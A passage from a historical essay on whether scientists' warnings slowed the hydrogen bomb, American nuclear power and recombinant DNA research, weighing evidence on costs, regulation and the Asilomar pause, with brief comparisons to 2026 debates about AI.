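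Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wrote that the United States should never build the Super. They argued that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that building it would not deter the Russians from doing the same. If the Russians used one, they wrote, America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because instruments outside a country would probably detect a test.

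Oppenheimer's critics later used this advice against him. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that at his 1954 security hearing he agreed that the majority had opposed the programme itself, not only a crash effort.

Truman asked three officials to advise him. David Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed the bomb and the Secretary of Defense favoured it, which left the decision largely to Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State. Acheson could not see how to persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950 the three men met Truman for seven minutes, and he approved the project.

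The advice delayed the programme by three months at most. Engineering problems delayed it longer, until Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951. Fermi, Rabi and the physicist Hans Bethe, all former opponents, then did some work on it. A last attempt by scientists to stop the first full test failed, and the United States exploded the device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon in November 1955.

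Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on American weapons, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. York may be right that the United States could safely have waited, and Sakharov may be right that waiting would not have stopped the Soviet programme.

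The warnings did not visibly slow the growth of nuclear arsenals. By official count, the United States had 2 warheads in 1945, 299 in 1950 and about 18,600 in 1960, an average increase of about 51% a year in the 1950s. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 in 1960.

### Fallout and the test ban

Scientists had more success with a narrower warning about fallout from bomb tests. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive fallout reached Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that September. The chemist Linus Pauling and others later argued that fallout would cause cancers and genetic defects around the world. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

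Teller replied, correctly, that fallout gave people much less radiation than natural sources did. This did not refute Pauling, because if harm is proportional to dose even at very low doses, a tiny risk to each of three billion people still means many deaths. If doses below some threshold are safe, fallout may cause none. Neither side could settle the question by counting cases, since nobody could tell a cancer caused by fallout from any other.

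The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only nuclear powers, stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, and the United States carried out about 700 more. France and China did not sign, and kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Even so, radioactive carbon in the northern atmosphere, which tests had nearly doubled, began to fall.

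Governments could detect explosions in the air from abroad, as Fermi and Rabi had expected, but they could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty left out underground tests. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets offered at most three.

It is hard to say how much credit Pauling and his colleagues deserve, because the 1954 accident frightened the public and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more eager to reach an agreement. But from the accident alone, people would have learned only that it was dangerous to be near a test. Scientists argued that tests also harmed people thousands of miles away.

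### Why the warnings did not slow the bomb

Conant and other opponents of the hydrogen bomb blamed secrecy for their failure to stop it, because Truman had barred officials and scientific advisers from discussing it in public. Opinion polls support them only in part. Galison and Bernstein cite one from early 1950 in which 73% backed the bomb and 18% did not, though about half wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. Secrecy cannot explain the failure of the Baruch Plan, since the public widely debated international control in 1946.

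Rivalry explains more. In 1939 it made the French physicists doubt that others would keep their results secret, and in 1950 it decided Acheson's vote. It also explains why secrecy succeeded in 1940, when withholding results helped the physicists' own side in the war. Bethe at first refused to join the hydrogen bomb project, but changed his mind when he came to believe the Soviets might build one first.

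State ownership made the bombs harder to stop in one way and easier in another. Governments paid for them and were the only customers, so retailers and insurers could not apply commercial pressure. But a handful of officials could have stopped the American programme quickly, which nobody could have done with leaded petrol.

The lack of a substitute mattered too. The advisers of 1949 proposed relying on atomic bombs instead of the Super, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it "intolerable" for only the Soviets to have the larger weapon. Underground testing could replace testing in the air, and governments accepted it.

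Scientists had more influence as promoters than as critics. Galison and Bernstein trace the hydrogen bomb to a group of scientists who kept raising the idea with political leaders, though they conclude that pressure from scientists on either side did not sway Truman and Acheson. Wellerstein considers the secrecy system Szilard's most important contribution. Its founders had expected the system to be temporary, but it long outlasted the war.

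### The bomb in the AI debate of 2026

Writers on AI drew opposite lessons from this history in the autumn of 2026. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recalls the magazine's own calls for world control of the bomb in 1945, which the Cold War defeated within months. The article finds the same fear of rivals in AI and offers little hope of a halt. This is a fair reading of the Baruch Plan, but the comparison leaves out the later test ban, a smaller agreement that two bitter rivals did reach.

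The physicist Oh Se-jung argued in September that humanity has managed nuclear weapons reasonably well, and he gave much of the credit to arms-control talks and the non-proliferation treaty. He did not expect these methods to transfer easily to AI, because governments build nuclear weapons in large plants that others can watch, whereas private companies build most AI.

An essay in Common Dreams cited the Manhattan Project as evidence that scientists have considerable influence, and therefore responsibility. Physicists' censorship of their own journals in 1940 supports this. The 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb fits less well, since almost all the advisers opposed the bomb and the government found other scientists willing to do the work.

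## Nuclear power: expert dissent, accidents and rising costs

American utilities ordered 44 nuclear reactors in 1973, more than in any other year. Orders then collapsed just as oil prices jumped, borrowing became expensive and demand for electricity fell behind the utilities' forecasts. Scientists and engineers had been warning about reactors since 1969, but these economic changes make it hard to tell how much the warnings contributed to the collapse.

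A reactor splits uranium atoms to boil water, and the steam drives a turbine. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but the radioactive material left in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at first about 7% as much as before the shutdown. If the cooling water escapes, this heat can melt the core. Plants therefore have emergency systems to flood the core, and a containment building of steel and concrete around it. Until 1967, engineers trusted the containment to hold even if the core melted, according to *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2019), a history by the US nuclear regulator's own historian. That year, a task force of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, concluded that a melted core might breach the containment of the new, larger plants, which meant that safety depended on the emergency cooling.

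### Dissent from inside and outside the industry

In October 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who studied radiation at the Livermore laboratory with AEC money, criticized the AEC's limit on public exposure. They calculated that if every American received the full permitted dose, about 17,000 more people a year would get cancer, and later raised the figure to 32,000. The AEC replied that reactors released only a small fraction of the permitted amount. This did not contradict their estimate, which assumed exposure at the full limit. As in the dispute over fallout from bomb tests, their calculation assumed that harm stays proportional to dose even at very low doses.

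In 1971 the AEC proposed design targets about a hundred times stricter than the old limit. By Gofman and Tamplin's reasoning, a dose a hundred times smaller would cause 170 to 320 cancers a year if everyone received it, and very few people live close enough to a reactor to do so. Gofman and Tamplin therefore had a good case against the old limit, but their reasoning didn't support the claim, common among campaigners by 1977, that normal releases were already killing thousands.

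The dispute over emergency cooling began with an experiment in late 1970 and early 1971. AEC researchers heated a model core nine inches long (a real one is twelve feet), let its cooling water escape and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the original break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in more than size, but nobody had predicted the result. The AEC tried to keep the result quiet and issued interim rules in June 1971. The news leaked, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group led by the physicist Henry Kendall and an economics graduate student, Daniel Ford, reported that the emergency systems were "likely to fail".

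Public hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973. Industry representatives objected to Ford as a technical expert, but he asked a series of questions that the AEC's head of reactor research could not answer. More damagingly for the AEC, several of its own staff and laboratory researchers shared the critics' doubts. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory and strongly supported nuclear power, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate computer calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments.

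The final rules of December 1973 lowered the maximum temperature for the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, and AEC staff expected that some plants would have to cut their output by up to 20%. Kendall called the changes cosmetic, while the industry said they might be ruinously expensive. According to Walker, the hearings contributed significantly to the AEC's abolition. Congress split up the agency in 1974, and a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975.

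In February 1976 three engineers, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh, resigned from General Electric's reactor division and called nuclear power "a technological monster that threatens all future generations". They had 54 years at the company between them, families to support and no new jobs waiting, so it is hard to call their warning self-interested. General Electric pointed out that it employed hundreds of other nuclear engineers. Bridenbaugh had worried in particular about a containment design called Mark I. Five of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had this design when the plant lost power and cooling in 2011 and released radioactive material. He was right to doubt the design, although he had feared a different sequence of events.

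The public heard from eminent experts on both sides. In January 1975, 34 scientists, eleven of them Nobel laureates, declared there was "no reasonable alternative" to more nuclear power. Hans Bethe, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, helped draft the statement. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader came to their press conference with a letter from eight scientists, five of them laureates, opposing rapid expansion. That August a Harris poll found 63% of Americans in favour of expanding nuclear power and 19% against.

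### The Reactor Safety Study

The government's fullest reply to the critics was the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in October 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), directed it. His team started from events such as a broken pipe and drew an "event tree" of what could follow, depending on which safety systems worked. For each system they drew a "fault tree", which traced its failure back to individual valve and pump failures and human mistakes, and they estimated how often each of these happened.

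Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in a hundred. The chance of both in a given year is then one in a million, if the two failures are independent. Multiplying the probabilities understates the risk when a single cause can disable several systems together. In March 1975, at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the sealant around some cables. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling on one reactor and part of it on another. Operators cooled both cores by other means, and nobody was hurt.

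The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its summary compared the danger to the public from a hundred reactors with that from meteorites. In 1978 an NRC-commissioned review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis judged the method sound but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. Data on many failures were thin, and the team had trouble accounting for single events, like the fire, that cause several failures at once. Lewis's group could not say whether the estimate was too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

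Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island. The emergency cooling started, but the operators misread their instruments and turned it down, and about half the core melted. The containment largely held, and little radiation escaped. American reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years. If the chance of a core melt was one in 20,000 per reactor per year, as estimated, the probability of one in that time was about one in 40, so the accident suggests that the estimate was too low but does not prove it. The critics had concentrated on a large pipe break that the emergency cooling could not handle. The accident was closer to the small leaks and human error to which Rasmussen's team had given more weight.

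### Orders and cancellations before 1979

Walker gives the number of orders for most of the boom and the slump.

| Years | Reactors ordered | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–65 | 22 | General Electric sells a plant at a low fixed price (1963) |
| 1966–68 | 68 | Utilities join the rush |
| 1971 | 23 | Critics challenge the emergency cooling rules |
| 1972 | 39 | Hearings under way |
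| 1973 | 44 | Hearings end in July, oil crisis begins in October |
| 1975–78 | 11 | Reactor Safety Study, engineers' resignations |

Reactor orders nearly doubled between 1971 and 1973, while the emergency cooling dispute was at its height. By September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of the 191 plants they were planning or building, and by November 1975 they had delayed 122 and cancelled nine. In 1973 the AEC expected more than 1,000 reactors by 2000, but by 1978 the Department of Energy expected 500 at most.

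Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman, who study energy costs, counted reactor cancellations in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011). Utilities eventually cancelled more than half of the reactors they ordered, including every one ordered after 1973. About 40% of the cancellations came before 1979, so the accident could not have caused them, but it may well have caused some of the rest.

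### Demand and interest rates

Until the early 1970s American electricity use grew by about 7% a year, and utilities planned for this to continue. After the oil shock of 1973 growth fell to about 3%. A utility that ordered a plant in 1973 for delivery ten years later would have expected to sell 97% more electricity by then. At 3% a year it would sell only 34% more, so nearly two thirds of the planned expansion would have been unnecessary. Utilities like to have 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand. Koomey and Hultman show that this margin reached 35% in 1975 and stayed at 30% or more until at least 1984.

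Utilities also postponed coal plants, which faced no comparable safety campaign. Coal plants are the nearest thing to a control group, and their postponement suggests that much of the slump had nothing to do with warnings. Utilities cut nuclear plants more heavily because they cost more to build, and some utilities that were short of money switched to coal.

Interest rates, which peaked at about 20% around 1980, widened that difference. A utility pays interest on a half-built plant for years before it sells any electricity. According to Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. If the building work had cost the same in both periods, the larger share of interest alone would have raised the total cost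 by about 86%. Some of the increase in interest was due to slower construction, though, and safety rules caused part of the delay.

### How much of the cost came from safety rules

If the warnings contributed to the slump, they most plausibly did so through safety rules. When a physicist's doubts about a cooling system lead the regulator to tighten a rule, engineers have to redesign half-finished plants, which then take longer and cost more to build. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of countries that turned down nuclear power, reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. It attributes the increases to the NRC's increasingly strict rules, especially changes made during construction. Korzekwa's *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*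 (2023) makes the stronger claim that safety oversight raised the cost of American plants tenfold.

This attributes nearly all of the increase to regulation, which is hard to defend. The early plants used as the baseline look cheap partly because the manufacturers paid some of the bill. In 1963 General Electric sold the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting a loss, to create a market. Westinghouse followed, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such contracts. Utilities then ordered reactors of up to 1,100 megawatts when nobody had run one larger than 200, and sometimes began building with as little as 10% of the design finished.

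Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure the effect of regulation directly. They found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 for one common type of plant. They then modelled the cost of one component, the containment building, from the thickness of the walls, the price of steel and the speed at which workers installed material. They attributed about 30% of the rise in its direct cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspectors and procedures interfering with the work, another 30% or so to research and redesign, and about 40% to problems such as poor morale, missing tools and badly scheduled crews.

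People often quote that 30% as the share of nuclear costs due to regulation, but it covers only the increase in the cost of the containment. The containment was 3 to 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, and four fifths of the increase came after 1987, long after the orders had stopped. The figure may also be too low, because the designers who thickened the walls had safety partly in mind, and constantly changing rules can damage morale. Productivity in nuclear construction fell five to six times as fast as in American construction generally, with a sharp drop between 1979 and 1980, just after the accident. The new rules seem to have caused at least part of that drop.

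The Congressional Budget Office concluded in 1979 that about 80% of the delay at reactors under construction came from private events and decisions unrelated to the NRC's rulings. But if a utility redesigned its pipes because it expected a new rule, the delay could have counted as private, so regulation may have caused more than the remaining 20%. The estimate also predates most of the rules that followed Three Mile Island.

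### Local opposition

Citizens' objections helped stop three projects in New York City and California in the early 1960s, years before Gofman and Tamplin spoke up. But most plants in the boom met little or no opposition. In 1976 California's voters rejected restrictions on nuclear power by two to one, and six other states voted the same way that November.

Opponents gained more power after the accident. In the mid-1980s, Lanouette described the Shoreham plant on Long Island in the *Wilson Quarterly* as a success by the standards of the time, since its owner had finished it after twelve years and $4.2 billion. But it never went into commercial service, because new federal rules required evacuation plans for the area around each plant, and the county government decided that no plan could work and refused to take part. The state took over the plant and dismantled it.

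### France, South Korea and Germany

If reactors became more expensive everywhere, American warnings could not be the main reason. But when Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries for *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), they found much milder increases outside the United States, and declines in some countries and periods. They concluded that rising costs are not inherent to the technology. In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus blames Three Mile Island for soaring costs at plants then under construction and says the United States stopped building as a result, but the record of reactor orders contradicts the second claim.

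Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that the study left out interest, which is a large part of a nuclear plant's real cost. They argued that its figure of €73 billion for France was too low, and that the total was about €106 billion with all engineering costs and interest included. Only South Korea showed falling costs in the modern era, and its figures came from the national utility without an independent audit. The critics are right that investors have to count interest, but leaving it out is useful for judging the effect of regulation. Neither side disputes that costs rose far faster in the United States than in France.

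The French government went ahead with nuclear power despite scientists' warnings. France had little oil of its own, and after the oil shock it adopted a huge reactor programme in 1974 without a parliamentary debate. In February 1975 about 400 French scientists publicly urged people to refuse the plants until they knew the risks. Protesters had few ways to intervene, and the state utility built the plants, which came to supply about 70% of the country's electricity.

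South Korea also had the advantages of a state-backed builder and repeated designs. It aimed to get 60% of its electricity from nuclear power, but AI Impacts reports that it stalled at about 30% after Fukushima and a 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts.

Germany's anti-nuclear movement grew out of a local fight over a plant at Wyhl and helped to found the Green Party. No reactor construction began there after 1982. A government that included the Greens chose a slow phase-out around 2000. Angela Merkel's government later postponed it, but reversed course within months of the Fukushima accident in 2011, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. Italy had closed its four plants by 1990, after a referendum that followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. These decisions lowered the ceiling of the adoption curve to zero in both countries, while France kept its reactors running after both accidents.

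### What slower adoption cost

Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, and emissions equal to 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would otherwise have supplied the electricity, and multiplied the amount from each fuel by its average death rate. Their estimate covers only reactors that were built, but it implies that building a coal plant instead of a reactor did a lot of harm.

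AI Impacts makes that second calculation for the United States. If reactors supplied another fifth of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, they would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year by replacing coal, or about 2,000 by replacing gas. The study uses 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. It also estimates that the added nuclear power would directly save $16 billion a year compared with coal, and little or nothing compared with gas.

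The money figure is weak because it assumes that nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. One step in that estimate takes a price of $150, assumes that 80% of it is construction, and divides the construction part by four to match South Korean costs, which gives $60. Koomey and colleagues distrust the South Korean figures, and nothing shows that lighter regulation alone would bring such costs to Georgia or South Carolina. The estimate of deaths is firmer, because coal is so much more dangerous that no plausible correction to the nuclear figure would close the gap. It still depends on which fuel nuclear power replaces, which in the 1980s would often have been coal and today would more often be gas.

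For Germany, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared the actual power system with a model in which the closed reactors kept running. According to AI Impacts, they found that closing about half the reactors cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. They estimated the benefits, from avoided accident risk and waste, at about $0.2 billion a year. The reactors' construction costs had already been paid, so the disputes about American building costs do not affect the result. To change the balance, the value placed on avoiding a rare catastrophe would have to be many times higher.

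### Data centres and the return of demand

The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until September 2019, although its licence lasted until 2034. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand among the reasons for reactor closures in the United States. Then technology companies began looking for power for AI data centres. The plant's owner, Constellation, agreed to reopen the reactor and sell all its electricity to Microsoft, and Amazon invested in plans for small reactors in Virginia and Washington state, according to C3 News Magazine. In June 2026, *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* (Jamison, 2026) described some of the world's largest technology companies as suddenly embracing nuclear power.

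The US is also loosening its nuclear rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactor licences within 18 months and to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the nuclear safety specialists Guerra and Khlaaf argue against weakening nuclear regulation for the sake of AI.

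Most of this revival is still only planned. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that delays and cost overruns ended earlier American revivals. The two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, the first in decades that American builders had both started and finished, entered service in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion. The Capitol Forum's *Nuclear Won’t Save the AI Buildout* adds that the country still has no permanent storage site for its most radioactive waste. Carnegie's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that towns may resist if they bear the risks but receive little of the money.

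### How much credit the warnings deserve

The warnings probably had little to do with the collapse in American orders. Utilities were ordering more reactors than ever when critics had their most receptive audience, and they stopped when demand and money ran short. *Forbes* did say in 1975 that the antinuclear coalition had "certainly slowed" the industry, but it was easier for executives to blame protesters than to admit that their own forecasts had been wrong.

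The warnings had more effect on plants already under construction. They led to stricter rules on radiation and emergency cooling, which added to costs and delays. A reasonable starting estimate is that regulation as a whole caused a fifth of the delay before 1979, though this may be somewhat low. Outside critics account for only part of that share, since the AEC's own advisers had raised the problem of melting cores by 1966, and inspectors kept finding cracked pipes and damaged fuel without prompting from Kendall or Ford.

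After 1979 the effect of the warnings is much harder to separate from the effect of the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident released so little radiation that the public might have seen it as just an expensive breakdown if experts had not spent the previous decade arguing about core melts. Even so, utilities had no reason to order reactors in the early 1980s, because they had 30% or more spare capacity. Germany is the strongest case for the critics' influence, since its government closed working reactors that were cheap to run. Those closures took an organised party, forty years of campaigning and the Fukushima accident in Japan.

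## Recombinant DNA: biologists who paused their own experiments

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. The easiest early method, which biochemists in California worked out in 1972, starts with an enzyme called EcoRI that cuts DNA at a particular short sequence. The cut leaves loose ends that stick to the ends of any other DNA the same enzyme has cut. A researcher can mix fragments from a frog and a bacterium, let them pair up, and seal the joints with a second enzyme. If one fragment is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, the bacteria will copy the frog DNA too as they multiply. They may also make the protein that the added DNA codes for, which is how bacteria can produce human insulin.

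The bacterium was usually a strain of *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a species that lives in the human gut. Biologists worried that a strain carrying a cancer gene from a virus, or a gene for antibiotic resistance, might infect a laboratory worker and pass the new DNA to other bacteria. Nobody had fallen ill from such an infection, so the biologists could not cite deaths like those at Bayway, or even a failed test like the one that alarmed critics of reactor cooling.

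### An experiment postponed in 1971

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, into *E. coli*. That June she described the plan at a summer course taught by Robert Pollack at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Pollack contacted Berg and insisted he stop the experiment. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Mertz already had doubts about genetic engineering and gave up the project herself. Berg at first saw no real danger, but he suspended the work that winter.

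In June 1972 Mertz easily joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid using EcoRI, then sterilised the result instead of putting it into bacteria. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used the same technique on plasmids unrelated to tumour viruses. In March 1973 they showed that bacteria would copy the joined DNA. If Mertz's molecules had worked as she expected, her group could have done this about nine months earlier. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, then cloned frog DNA with Cohen and Boyer without telling Berg, who was upset when he found out. The restraint of Berg's laboratory therefore delayed the field by less than a year, and its rivals got much of the credit.

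Berg also tested his staff's blood and found antibodies to SV40 in everyone. None of them was ill, but the virus was clearly getting out of the glassware. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* points out that many of the people now handling viruses were biochemists, who thought of them as chemical reagents and had not learned a microbiologist's precautions.

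### The letter of July 1974

Boyer announced the plasmid result at a conference in June 1973, and some of the younger scientists there were alarmed. The two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences that "certain hybrid molecules may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public". The Academy turned to Berg, who formed a committee. In a letter to *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

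1. Giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already carry, or new combinations of resistance genes that did not exist in nature.
2. Linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

They did not ask anyone to stop joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, as Morrow had done with frog DNA, but said nobody should do it "lightly". They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Cohen and Boyer both signed, although the first type of experiment was close to Cohen's research.

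According to the National Library of Medicine, scientists universally observed the pause. This was easier because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the committee had promised an international meeting early the next year. Biologists could also use the new technique in the meantime by choosing a less worrying gene.

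### Asilomar and containment

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. A majority agreed to resume the research under strict conditions. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles they adopted: researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the strictness of the containment should match the estimated risk. The general pause had lasted seven months, though the participants kept some experiments off limits, including certain ones with resistance genes.

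The NIH turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. Each experiment got a physical containment level and a biological one.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the deadliest known germs |
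| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain unlikely to settle in the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 weakened so that about one bacterium in 100 million survives outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had confirmed by feeding it to animals |

Biological containment, the newer idea, was a second barrier in case physical containment failed, but it was not absolute. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so if a litre of an EK2 strain spilled, about 10,000 might survive. Regulators therefore combined the physical and biological scales. The guidelines applied only to researchers with NIH money, which in 1976 meant nearly all of them, so they did not cover the companies that were about to appear.

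### The insulin race

Insulin is the best test of how much the rules delayed research, because three groups were trying to make it in bacteria and each dealt with the rules differently.

| Group | Source of the DNA | What the rules did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF | Rat cells | The group used a plasmid before the NIH certified it, and had to destroy the bacteria | Rat insulin gene, 1977 |
| Harvard | Rat, then human cells | The group borrowed a P3 laboratory, then went to England | Rat proinsulin, July 1978; human attempt failed |
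| Genentech | Synthetic | The strictest rules did not apply | Human insulin, August 1978 |

The UCSF breach began in January 1977, seven months after the NIH issued its guidelines. Axel Ullrich, a young researcher, believed that the NIH had cleared the plasmid for use. The group learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria for another month. It later published the same result from an experiment with a certified plasmid, finished just three weeks after that plasmid was certified. Yi reports that some people doubted whether the group had done the work as described. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

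Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard had no P3 laboratory of its own and had been using MIT's for a year (The Harvard Crimson, 1978). Work with human insulin DNA required a P4 laboratory, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is, had banned P4 work. So in 1978 Gilbert took the experiment to Porton Down, the British centre for research on biological weapons. There the team found that it had brought the wrong gene. Chira (1978) reported in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* that a speck of dry rat DNA on a glass tube or gel plate had contaminated the human material, and the scientists had isolated the gene for rat insulin, which they already had. They planned to try again in January.

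Genentech, which Boyer had founded in April 1976 with the investor Robert Swanson, avoided the problem by using a synthetic gene. The NIH mainly worried that a fragment of natural DNA might carry an unknown virus gene, but a gene that chemists assembled from scratch would contain only what they put in it. In February 1977 Boyer arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at a hospital near Los Angeles, to build one. Riggs later said the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". The company first tried the method on a smaller hormone, then produced human insulin in August 1978 and announced it on 6 September.

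The rules probably delayed human insulin by a year at most. UCSF had the rat insulin gene in early 1977, so without restrictions someone might have cloned the human one later that year. But getting bacteria to make the protein was a separate problem, and Gilbert's group did not manage it even with the rat gene until July 1978. Synthetic DNA could replace the cloned human gene, and using it may not have been any slower.

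More than four years passed between the announcement and the drug's approval. The NIH began to relax its rules on DNA from higher organisms in late 1978, so the rules can explain little of this gap. The drug company Eli Lilly, which had signed a contract with Genentech, still had to produce insulin in bulk and test it. According to *Strategies to Enhance Periplasmic Recombinant Protein Production Yields in Escherichia coli*, two strains of bacteria each made one half of the molecule, and chemists then purified and joined the halves. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the insulin, sold as Humulin, in 1982. In the meantime, diabetics had continued to use insulin from pigs and cattle.

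Research on tumour viruses was probably delayed longer than work on insulin, because Berg's committee had deferred it outright and no synthetic alternative was available. Overall, the biologists' warning led to a seven-month halt and slowed research for about three years, with no sign that it reduced the technology's eventual adoption.

### The Cambridge review

In February 1976 Harvard used a classified advertisement in a local newspaper to announce a public meeting about its planned P3 laboratory. The advertisement did not mention recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the laboratory, and an alternative weekly put the dispute on its cover. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, who had been picking fights with Harvard for years, held a hearing on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines.

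The city council began with a three-month moratorium on recombinant work and asked a board of residents to assess the danger (Scheffler, *Asilomar Goes Underground*, 2025). The board included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, and ran its hearings rather like a trial. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some added restrictions and health checks for laboratory staff. The council made these recommendations law. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had signed the 1974 letter, wrote "We need to be cloning now" in a complaint to his university that the city forbade experiments the NIH allowed.

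Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The popular explanation, given in an Observer opinion piece (2026), is that companies settled there "precisely because the ground rules were known".

Scheffler found good evidence for this in the files of Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found. In 1980 one of its managers preferred Cambridge, despite its stricter rules, because "the battle […] has been fought" there while neighbouring towns remained uncertain. The experience of another firm, the Genetics Institute, suggests he was right. It first sought a site in Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA, and 200 residents came to a meeting to question it. The aldermen would not issue a permit, and the firm gave up on the site. After more protests in Boston, it moved to Cambridge in 1982. Banks later asked Cambridge for proof that a firm had passed the city's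 review before they would lend money for a building.

The same files also contain evidence against the claim. Biogen's scientific advisers called being close to MIT or Harvard "of key importance", which practically meant Cambridge, whatever its rules. The city had accidentally repealed the rules in 1978, so they were not in force when Biogen applied, and the company helped write the new ones. Biotechnology also grew faster at first in California, where Genentech chose South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation. Clear rules seem to have given Cambridge an advantage over neighbours that had not yet had the argument. It is much harder to show that Cambridge did better than it would have if nobody had raised the alarm. In 1977 and 1978, the rules mainly slowed its scientists down.

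### Criticisms of Asilomar

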